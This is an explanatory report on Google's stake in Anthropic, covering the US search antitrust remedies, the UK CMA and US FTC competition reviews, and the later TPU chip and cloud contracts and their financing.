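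FTX's bankruptcy is also evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts. Its administrators had to sell a large stake in Anthropic in 2024, and Anthropic's valuation still roughly tripled in its next funding round. But Google's stake was larger, and buyers of the FTX shares knew that Google and Amazon were still supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic added that the restrictions would give an "unjustified windfall" to larger competitors, naming OpenAI, Meta and Google's Gemini, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*. If Anthropic was right, a remedy meant to weaken Google would have helped Google's own AI models. Whether it was right depended on how easily it could replace Google's support. It could raise money elsewhere, as the March round showed, but it also rented Google's computers. The Justice Department later described the measure as a ban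 on owning or acquiring "any investment or interest" in certain companies, which would have let Anthropic keep renting Google's computers after a sale. Brown's warning about the end of the whole relationship therefore described something more serious than losing a shareholder.

Anthropic also argued in its request that the proposal had surprised it, because Google's AI investments "were never part of this case". Two weeks later the plaintiffs opposed Brown's testimony, though they did not object to the brief. They answered that Anthropic had known since October 2024 that the case might separate it from Google, and that too little time remained before the April hearing to question Brown and obtain the relevant documents.

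Brown does not seem to have testified. A witness list in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) includes people from OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft but nobody from Anthropic. The plaintiffs had stopped asking for a sale by the time the hearing began, so his evidence mattered less.

### What the filings disclosed about Google's stake

Anthropic had to describe Google's shares to the court to argue that Google should keep them. The public versions of its filings left out the sensitive details, which The New York Times published on 11 March 2025. The newspaper reported that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, had invested more than $3 billion in total, and had no voting rights, board seat or board observer.

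These terms support Anthropic's claim to be independent of Google. Google had no right to help choose directors or block a merger, as large shareholders often can, or to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

The 15% limit applied to Google's share of Anthropic, not to the dollar amount it could invest. A 15% stake was worth about $9.2 billion in March 2025 and about $27 billion at the September 2025 valuation. Google could also invest more whenever Anthropic diluted its stake by selling shares to other investors. The limit did not affect Google's influence as a supplier of computing.

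The 14% figure was higher than the 10% that CNBC had reported in January, probably because the lower figure was out of date. In February 2023, Mollman put the stake that Google was buying for $300 million at "roughly 10%". Almost two years later, *Google to Invest $1 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic* (Waters, 2025) gave 10% as the stake resulting from $2 billion of investment, and in March 2025 GZERO Media's *The Justice Department ends its attempt to make Google sell its AI* gave the same percentage for $3 billion.

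Google's stake is unlikely to have stayed the same throughout. The May 2023 funding round alone created new shares equal to about 9% of Anthropic, which would have reduced a 10% stake to about 9.1% unless its owner bought more. Google took part in that round and later lent Anthropic money through notes that could become shares. Its stake could have returned to 10% by coincidence by January 2025, but reporters or their sources were more likely repeating the 2023 figure.

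If so, Google may already have owned 13% or 14% before the January investment, and the difference between the two figures is almost useless for estimating how much of Anthropic the new money bought.

The filings are the better source for the size of Google's stake, but the date of the 14% figure is uncertain. Anthropic submitted them between mid-February and 7 March, and its funding round closed in early March. If the figure dates from before the round closed, the new shares would have reduced Google's stake to about 13.2%, unless Google bought some of them.

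### From a forced sale to advance notice

The plaintiffs withdrew the demand for a sale on 7 March 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) explains that evidence gathered for the remedies hearing showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", but it does not identify that evidence. Anthropic's filings had warned of such consequences three weeks earlier and may have contributed to the decision, but the department had also been collecting evidence from other companies.

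Mintz attributed the withdrawal to politics. The Biden administration had made the original proposal, and the Trump administration, which withdrew it, favoured lighter regulation of AI. That may be part of the reason, but the department was still pressing the case. It wanted Google to sell Chrome, its web browser, and to stop paying other companies to promote its search engine.

The department was also still worried that Google could use its "sizable capital" to influence AI companies. It now proposed that Google notify the plaintiffs 30 days before buying any interest in a company that competed with it in search or controlled a generative AI product. Google would have had to give the same notice before starting or expanding a partnership with such a company. This would have given the plaintiffs time to challenge a deal before it closed.

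US law already requires companies to give notice of acquisitions above a minimum size, which was $126.4 million in 2025. The plaintiffs wanted to remove that minimum for Google. Their proposal could also have mattered for large investments in Anthropic, because the existing law applies to purchases of voting securities and assets and would not ordinarily cover non-voting shares, even if they cost $1 billion.

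Anthropic also opposed the new proposal. In a brief filed on 9 May with two technology industry groups, Engine Advocacy and TechNet, it argued that advance notice would create a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies and would probably stop such investments. It said that without Google's support for companies like Anthropic, only the largest technology companies would develop the most advanced AI (Godoy, 2025, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*).

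Anthropic's experience makes this prediction hard to accept. Google apparently invested $1 billion in January 2025 despite a proposal that might have forced it to sell everything it held in Anthropic. A 30-day wait would have been a much smaller deterrent. The comparison is weaker if Google was only keeping an earlier promise. The burden of notifying the government could also matter more for a small investment than for one of $1 billion. The plaintiffs called the requirement "minimally burdensome". In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the requirement was justified because Google's search business gave it an advantage in generative AI, and that the requirement did not threaten innovation.

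### What the court decided

On 2 September 2025 Mehta refused to require notice. He wrote that the requirement "bears no relationship to Google's anticompetitive conduct", because Google had maintained its monopolies through distribution contracts and the court had found no illegal acquisition or joint venture. Anthropic had made much the same argument in February.

Mehta relied partly on the Microsoft antitrust case, in which a court had rejected a broader duty to report investments. He also cited *Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision that the plaintiffs had used to support their own proposals. The plaintiffs emphasised that a court may forbid conduct of the same type as the original violation, and they thought Google could use AI investments to protect the same monopoly by other means. Mehta regarded the investments as a separate matter and emphasised that a court may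 not use a remedy to prevent unrelated future violations.

Judge Amit Mehta did not rule on a forced sale of Google's AI investments, because the plaintiffs no longer wanted one. His reasoning suggests that he would have refused it. He rejected a forced sale of Chrome because Google had not used the browser to impose its illegal restraints, and Google's shares in Anthropic had even less to do with the case.

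The court's findings about the AI market also weakened the argument for a sale. Mehta found that generative AI was highly competitive and that its developers had access to a lot of capital. OpenAI had estimated its own share of US chatbot use in December 2024 at about 85%, compared with 7% for Gemini and 3% for Claude. Anthropic was therefore not the obvious choice if Google wanted to protect its search business by owning part of a dangerous rival. But early market shares are a poor guide to later ones, and the plaintiffs were worried about companies that might become rivals. The finding about capital also weakens Anthropic's warning that it would struggle to raise money without Google.

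Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* objected that none of Google's AI competitors had a similarly large customer base, and that Google was adding AI to all its products. It also criticised the opinion for overlooking Google's cloud infrastructure. Anthropic depended on that infrastructure, and would still have done so if Google had sold its shares in the company.

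The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta signed on 5 December, contains no restriction on AI investments.

| Stage | Google's existing AI investments | New AI investments |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' proposal, November 2024 | Google must sell them | Banned |
| Plaintiffs' revised proposal, March 2025 | Google may keep them | 30 days' notice |
| Court's opinion, September 2025 | No ruling on a sale | Notice requirement refused |
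| Final judgment, December 2025 | No restriction | No restriction |

The judgment took effect 60 days after Mehta signed it and lasts for six years, until early 2032. During that time Google can buy more of Anthropic without telling the plaintiffs in advance, unless another law requires notice.

Other parts of the judgment may help Anthropic compete with Google. The judgment bars Google from paying phone makers or wireless carriers to keep other companies' AI products off their devices. This rule covers products that Google does not own and that answer questions on a wide range of topics, and it appears to include Claude. Google must also supply some of its search data and search results to "qualified competitors", which can include AI developers. To qualify, Anthropic would have to meet security standards and show that it planned to invest and compete with Google in search or search advertising.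 Google's minority stake does not appear to disqualify it.

### The appeal

Both sides appealed to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which combined their appeals under No. 26-5023. The combined appeal covers both the 2024 finding that Google broke the law and the remedies, according to a brief by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The court had not scheduled oral argument by 4 August, when a group of academics filed the *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of the plaintiffs.

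In the appeal, Joel Thayer, a Washington lawyer, and Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, filed a joint brief supporting the plaintiffs. PPC Land described it as a bipartisan call for a tougher remedy that draws on Google's share of the market for AI models. A large market share for Google's own models is a separate concern from its minority stake in Anthropic, and a remedy for one need not affect the other.

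The appeal is unlikely to revive the request for a forced sale, because appeals courts generally review what a lower court decided and the plaintiffs withdrew the request before Mehta could rule on it. They can more easily challenge his refusal to require notice of new investments. If the appeals court finds that he took too narrow a view of his powers, it could send the remedies back to him to reconsider, and the plaintiffs could then try to present new evidence about AI. If the court instead overturns the 2024 finding that Google broke the law, the remedies will be overturned too, including the ones that could help Anthropic.

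## The UK and US competition reviews

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Google's influence over Anthropic and decided on 19 November 2024 that their partnership did not give Google enough influence to count as a merger. The plaintiffs in the search case had feared that Google could use its money to influence AI companies, but they never had to show that it had influenced Anthropic. On 17 January 2025, five days before the Financial Times reported the new $1 billion, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Google's with Anthropic. The staff raised several concerns but did not assess whether any of the companies had broken the law.

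### The UK merger inquiry

While looking into Amazon's investment in Anthropic in April 2024, the CMA learned of Google's special rights in the company from a side letter that Google and Anthropic had first signed eighteen months earlier. It sent Google questions in June, published a case page on the partnership in July and launched a formal inquiry later in the year. In September it decided that Amazon's partnership did not qualify for investigation, according to ITPro's *Industry body hits out at CMA*.

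UK law lets the CMA review a deal as a merger even if nobody buys a whole company, but the deal must first meet several legal tests. The CMA considers whether a deal harms competition only after the deal meets those tests, and it never reached that stage with Google and Anthropic.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One company gains at least material influence over the other | Not met |
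| UK turnover (an alternative to share of supply) | The target's UK turnover exceeds £70 million | Not met |
| Share of supply (an alternative to UK turnover) | The deal creates or increases a combined share of at least 25% of some category of goods or services in the UK | Left open |
| Time limit | The CMA acts within four months of the deal or of learning the material facts, whichever is later | No ruling |

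#### Material influence

Material influence is the lowest level of control that the law recognises. The CMA asks whether the investor can affect the other company's strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals. Investors usually gain this influence through votes and board seats, but a supply contract or a loan can also be enough.

Google had no votes and no right to appoint a director. Anthropic also told the CMA that, to its knowledge, no trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust worked or had ever worked at Google. This mattered because the trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and the number it elects was due to rise.

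The side letter did give Google a formal right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The published decision omits the list of issues and two further rights, at the companies' request. The CMA accepted that consultation rights could contribute to influence, but thought Google's were unlikely to be enough by themselves. Other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA also found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy.

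The stronger reason is the lack of evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google. Anthropic's managers could listen to every investor and still give more weight to one that supplied their computers. But the CMA reviewed many of the companies' internal documents and found no sign that Google was even trying to influence Anthropic's commercial policy.

The CMA then considered Google's role as a supplier. In an earlier decision on Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French AI developer, it had accepted that a contract for computing or distribution could create material influence if the developer came to depend on it. But Anthropic had other suppliers, sales channels and investors, and none of the agreements required it to get Google's consent before acting. The two companies were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters.

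The published decision omits the most useful figure for judging Anthropic's dependence on Google, which is the share of its computing that Google supplied. If Anthropic's spending with Google in 2024 matched the yearly average of their 2023 cloud contract, that share was a little under a third by cost. Amazon would have struggled to replace it quickly while chips were scarce, so having a second supplier does not prove that Anthropic was independent of Google.

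#### Turnover, share of supply and timing

Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million. Its worldwide revenue in 2024 was under £320 million at the exchange rate the CMA used, so the UK would have had to account for more than a fifth of it to pass that threshold. Anthropic would probably meet this test today, since 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 would be about £129 million.

The share of supply test could have replaced the turnover test, because a deal has to meet only one of them. The CMA considered using it on the basis that Gemini and Claude were two of the leading AI models, but did not need to decide the point after finding no material influence.

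The law firm Weil criticised the CMA for opening the case. The 2023 investments and cloud agreement were widely reported at the time, and the CMA sent its first letter well after the four-month limit. According to Weil, the CMA relied instead on the latest version of the side letter, which the companies had signed in August 2024 and not published. Weil doubted that its contents were material. If a revised private letter can restart the four-month period, companies can't be sure when an old deal is safe from review. But a strict limit running from the press reports would have shielded unreported rights from review.

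The CMA ruled only on the partnership "in its current form", so it did not approve the investment reported two months later. Another $1 billion could have made Anthropic more dependent on Google's money, but other investors invested $3.5 billion that March.

### The US study

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the commission to order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Lina Khan, who then chaired the commission, wanted to know whether the ties between these companies let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access", according to Fortune (2024). The companies supplied information until September 2024. FTC staff did not collect evidence from the companies' competitors or customers, so they could not measure how the ties affected competition.

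To protect confidential information, the FTC staff attributed many of their findings only to "at least one" partnership. The terms they linked to named companies came mainly from public sources.

| | Google and Anthropic | Amazon and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported investment | $2.55 billion | $8 billion | $13.75 billion |
| Ownership | Non-voting shares | Non-voting shares | Share of profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion |
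| Board | No link identified | No link identified | Observer seat until 2024; one person sat on both boards for over three years |
| Cloud commitment | At least $3 billion | At least $4 billion | "Billions", with Microsoft as exclusive provider |

Google's partnership was the smallest of the three, with about a tenth of the total investment. The clearest examples of control, the exclusive cloud contract and the board links, were in the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI.

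The anonymous findings describe closer relationships than the public terms suggest. At least one cloud company received advance notice of its partner's important decisions. The CMA's decision shows that Google had a right to consult, but not whether it received advance notice. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own API before offering it on the investor's cloud. Some cloud companies saw a full takeover of their partner as possible, while other companies were less receptive.

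The partners also shared information. At least one cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. At least one partnership allowed employees of one company to work inside the other, which one respondent called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. That probably describes Amazon or Microsoft better than Google, which already had a leading model in Gemini.

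#### The staff's three concerns

The staff's first concern was access to computing and skilled engineers. A cloud company with a stake in one developer might give it chips that other developers need. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed AI chips for short periods. If Google favoured Anthropic in this way, Anthropic's smaller rivals would suffer.

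Regulators also worried that AI developers would find it hard to switch cloud suppliers. OpenAI was still moving its systems to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies announced their partnership. Anthropic could move work between Google and Amazon more easily because it already used both.

The remaining concern was the cloud companies' access to sensitive information. All three develop models that compete with their partners' models, and all three run marketplaces where customers can choose either. Google can therefore see how much its cloud customers use Claude and how much they use Gemini. One company in the study described a risk that cloud companies would end up "cloning" their partners' research.

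The UK decision does little to address this concern, because the CMA was assessing whether Google had influence over Anthropic's policy. Google could learn a great deal from Anthropic without changing any of Anthropic's decisions. The CMA was reassured that contact between the companies was mostly technical, but the FTC staff thought valuable knowledge reached the cloud companies through technical contact.

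#### The commissioners' disagreement

All five commissioners voted to publish the study, but two of them, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the part that set out the three concerns. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that part speculation and advised readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves.

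Khan drew firmer conclusions from the same evidence, saying in the FTC's announcement that the study showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and expose sensitive information. Ferguson was right that the staff had not shown harm to competition, as the staff had said themselves. But the finding that cloud companies received confidential information came from the companies' own documents, and neither dissenter rejected that part of the study.

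The dissenters still had concerns about the partnerships. Ferguson wrote that the commission must make sure large technology companies do not "control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, thought the study left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were shaping AI markets. She also suggested examining whether contracts between these companies could restrict free speech.

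Their views soon carried more weight. *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore, 2025) pointed out that both were about to join the commission's new majority under President Trump. Ferguson became the commission's chair. Seven months later, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (Troutman, 2025) described the study's significance as still uncertain.

### Influence without votes

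The argument that Google has influence over Anthropic rests on what Google could withhold. Anthropic needs computing power every day and has repeatedly needed new money. Google provides both, so it could delay a delivery of chips, offer a worse price or decline to join the next funding round. It may not need to threaten any of this. The CMA's guidance recognises that a company may become less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects a conflict with an important investor. Such influence could leave little trace in internal documents, because managers might drop an idea before anyone wrote it down.

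The main reply is that Anthropic has several backers. If Google made unreasonable demands, Anthropic could buy more from Amazon and raise money elsewhere. Google would also lose a large customer and reduce the value of its own shares. Anthropic's choice of Amazon as its primary cloud provider in September 2023 supports this reply. Google already had a stake of about 10% and the consultation rights in the side letter, yet it did not prevent a decision that hurt its cloud business.

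Rival backers restrain each other only where their interests differ. Google and Amazon compete for Anthropic's spending, but both would lose if Anthropic built its own data centres or persuaded customers to buy directly from it. A second cloud investor could therefore add to the pressure on Anthropic not to do either. A second supplier also helps little in the short term if it has no spare chips.

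The public evidence favours the reply on Anthropic's largest decisions up to 2024. It says much less about smaller ones, such as when a new version of Claude reaches Google's cloud or how much it costs there. Several kinds of unpublished evidence would help to decide the matter:

- the share of Anthropic's computing that Google supplies, and how long it would take to move that work elsewhere
- the full text of Google's consultation rights, with records of when Google used them and whether Anthropic then changed its plans
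- Google's deliveries of scarce chips before and after a disagreement with Anthropic
- Google's internal rules on whether the people who develop Gemini can see Anthropic's data

Google's leverage over Anthropic has also changed since the two reviews. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Threatening to withhold money would now give Google less leverage, but threatening to delay computing could give it more. Google's lack of votes is also less informative than it was. Under the share structure in Anthropic's registration statement, the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so Google could not outvote it even with voting shares.

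### Later action by regulators

No authority in the UK, the US or the EU appears to have opened a new case about Google's stake, even after Google agreed in April 2026 to invest another $10 billion and possibly $30 billion more. Bloomberg reported the agreement in *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

In the UK, the CMA's case page, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), listed nothing later than the publication of the full decision in a copy archived in January 2026. The CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in 2025, which brought new duties to report transactions, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The CMA may therefore depend less on other cases to learn about Google's deals.

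US merger filings have become less burdensome, and Gail Slater, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, announced her departure in February 2026, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). The lighter filings probably make little difference to Google's stake, because purchases of non-voting shares do not ordinarily require a filing. Slater has since warned that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products, for example by giving them "preferential access to compute". Google could do this by using chips that Anthropic needs to run Gemini instead. Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026) quotes her warning and also mentions current US inquiries into the chip designer Arm and into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

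In a private US lawsuit, AI users in Florida and California accuse Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The claim concerns an alleged agreement between competitors and does not depend on Google's shares in Anthropic.

The EU is less likely to treat the stake as a merger because its law requires "decisive influence", a higher standard than the UK's material influence. Separately, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) reported on 4 December that Anthropic and OpenAI were likely to face EU investigations over incidents that summer.

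## The chip and cloud contracts

When Google invested its additional $1 billion, Anthropic's largest publicly reported commitment to Google's cloud was the 2023 contract for more than $3 billion over four years. By November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. It had also arranged to get large numbers of Google's TPU chips through Broadcom, a US company that develops and supplies them for Google.

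### The October 2025 agreement

On 23 October 2025, Google and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would use up to one million TPUs. Neither company announced a minimum. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) put the deal's value at tens of billions of dollars and forecast well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. A day earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Google in Talks on Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Deal* (2025) had put the value in the high tens of billions.

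A gigawatt is a billion watts, about as much electricity as 800,000 average American homes use. Data centre companies measure capacity in watts because the available power often limits how many chips they can run, and because chip counts are hard to compare across different designs. If a million TPUs need more than a gigawatt, each needs more than a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling and networking.

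Anthropic rents some of the chips and buys the rest. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, estimated that Google would rent out 600,000 through its cloud for about $42 billion and that Broadcom would sell Anthropic the other 400,000 in finished racks for about $10 billion. The rent comes to about $70,000 per chip, compared with $25,000 for each purchased chip, presumably because it also covers buildings, electricity and years of operation. All three write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells chip industry data to investors. *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025) reports a second order to Broadcom, for $11 billion.

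Before Anthropic's purchase, Google had only rented TPUs out. A company called Fluidstack installs and maintains the purchased machines for Anthropic in data centres that belong to others. According to Patel and colleagues, Google took on a less visible risk by agreeing to step in if Fluidstack could not pay its data centre rent.

### Why Anthropic uses TPUs

Price is the main reason the companies have given. Google Cloud (2025) cited the chips' "price-performance and efficiency" and Anthropic's experience with them. Patel and colleagues estimated that Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, costs a large outside customer up to 30% less per hour than Nvidia's GB200, while its peak speed is about 10% lower. By those figures, the customer gets up to 29% more computing per dollar (0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.29). In a later comparison with other Nvidia chips, SemiAnalysis put the advantage at up to 50%. The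 companies removed the price of the chips from the contracts they published in 2026.

Google can charge less because Broadcom earns a smaller profit margin on TPUs than Nvidia does on its systems. But customers need skilled programmers to get the full benefit, because Google keeps its best TPU software for internal use. Anthropic employs former Google engineers who know the chips well.

TPUs also help customers bargain with Nvidia. Patel and colleagues calculated that before OpenAI had used any TPUs, it had saved about 30% on its Nvidia computing because it could threaten to buy them.

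Anthropic also runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign each job to a suitable chip. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic used its TPUs mainly for training. If that is still true, losing them would probably delay new models before it interrupted service to customers.

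### The April 2026 agreements

On 6 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of new TPU capacity, starting in 2027. It called this its largest computing commitment so far. Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of the capacity through Broadcom, according to Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives five gigawatts for the whole agreement, which would leave about 1.5 for Google to supply itself. Broadcom warned its investors that Anthropic's use of the new capacity depended on Anthropic's "continued commercial success", a condition Anthropic did not mention in its announcement.

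*Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) estimates that complete TPU systems sell for about $35 billion per gigawatt, or $122.5 billion for 3.5 gigawatts. Anthropic has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent for TPU equipment over five years, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters article carried by KSL. The similar amounts suggest that the lease covers the 3.5 gigawatts.

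Broadcom agreed to accept convertible notes instead of cash for up to $42 billion of Anthropic's rent, about a third of the total. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the terms. Anthropic can use the notes only to cover the quarterly fees on the equipment and never receives cash for them. A note normally carries interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during a "breach period" under the contract. The interest is added to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion if it stayed unpaid for five years. Converting the notes into shares could make Broadcom a significant shareholder in Anthropic.

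Other lenders are financing much of the equipment. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will borrow money to buy chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to support the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the senior loans, which are repaid first, so it will bear part of the loss if the old chips are worth little.

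It is unclear how much of the rent will reach Google. Kan and colleagues describe Google as the seller of complete TPU systems to companies of this kind, with more than $150 billion in outstanding orders, but Broadcom describes the equipment as its own. Google presumably earns something either way, because the chips use its designs.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic amended its registration statement on 2 November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments in that version.

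| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | After a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | After a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | After a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

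Anthropic owes these amounts even if it doesn't need the computing. If it used only $100 billion of Google's services, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. In the original filing, a week earlier, the minimum owed to Google was about $114.5 billion, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The companies kept amending their contract through October, which may explain the increase.

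An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year. The filing is the better source because Anthropic is legally responsible for what it tells investors. The press figure may still be accurate if it included other agreements or spending above the minimum.

Anthropic has also agreed to take more TPU capacity from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031, for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. The amount depends on delivery, prices and other conditions, and Anthropic leaves it out of its table of contractual commitments. Together with Google's minimum and the lease of TPU equipment, it brings spending that depends on Google's chips or cloud to between $370 billion and $400 billion, assuming the three do not overlap.

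Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure total $895.4 billion. News reports on the original filing gave totals from $542 billion to about $800 billion, depending on what they counted. Some of the $895.4 billion is less certain than the cloud minimums. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI division up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

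### How an invested dollar returns to Google

If Google buys $1 of new Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends the dollar on Google's cloud, Google makes about 36 cents of operating profit, assuming it earns its average cloud margin on sales to Anthropic. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.12 billion on revenue of $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The margin on sales to Anthropic may be lower, since such a large customer may get a lower price.

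| Step | Google's accounts | Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Google buys the shares | $1 less cash; $1 more in investments, an asset | $1 more cash; $1 more shareholders' equity; no revenue |
| Anthropic buys computing | $1 of revenue; 64 cents of costs | $1 of costs; $1 less cash |
| Result | Shares that cost $1; 64 cents less cash; 36 cents of operating profit | Computing worth $1; no extra cash |

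The shares have effectively cost Google 64 cents, but its accounts show an asset of $1 and revenue of $1. Both entries are legitimate because Google owns the shares and has supplied the computing. Accounting rules would cancel out a sale between the two companies if Google owned all of Anthropic, but not when it holds a minority stake of this size. With a convertible note, Google would record a loan as its asset, and Anthropic would record a debt.

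Google's stake in Anthropic can also change in value. If a later funding round raises Anthropic's valuation, Google may report an unrealised gain on its shares as well as the cloud revenue, even if Anthropic has not yet made a profit.

### Overstated demand and concentrated risk

Revenue usually shows that customers value a product enough to spend their own money on it. When a supplier funds a customer's purchases, its revenue can rise without showing this. Other companies may then take the sales as proof of demand and build data centres that nobody would need if the investment stopped.

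The timing of Google's deals supports this concern. In March 2026, Google signed both the new cloud contract with Anthropic and an agreement to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google Cloud's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, nearly doubled that quarter to more than $460 billion, according to Capital Brief's *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth*. Anthropic's current minimum equals about a quarter of that amount, although the companies agreed to part of that minimum later.

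Google has also become more exposed to a single customer. Average annual spending under the 2023 contract was less than 2% of Google Cloud's 2024 revenue. The new minimum averages $16.5 billion a year, or about 13% of Google Cloud's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic's sales collapsed, Google could lose cloud revenue, its shares in Anthropic could fall in value, and it might have to pay the data centre rent it has guaranteed.

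Broadcom has a similar problem because it both supplies Anthropic and lends it money. It expects Anthropic to become its largest computing customer in 2027. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at the investment bank Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that the industry's financing looked like "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies.

Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can reduce their use of Claude or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, while its own commitments include $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September. If it misses certain payments on the TPU lease, much of the remaining rent could become due immediately, and it might lose access to Broadcom's notes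 when it most needs them.

These arguments are more convincing about risk than about demand. If Anthropic would have paid for the same machines with money from customers or other investors, Google's investment did not create the sale.

### How much customers now pay for

Patel and colleagues rejected the charge of circular finance against Nvidia, which also invests in AI developers. They argued that Nvidia buys shares in its customers to avoid cutting prices. This addresses only part of the charge, because if an investment is really a discount, the supplier's revenue is overstated by the amount of the discount.

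Anthropic can now pay for its computing with money from customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, well below the period's revenue. The table compares that with earlier and later results.

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure cost | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
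| 2024 | Just under $0.4 billion | About $2.4 billion | About $6 |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $1.59 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

In 2024, customers paid for at most about a sixth of Anthropic's computing, and investors had to cover the rest. The charge was therefore largely right about where the money came from when Google invested in January 2025. It is much weaker for 2026, when revenue was nearly twice the cost of computing.

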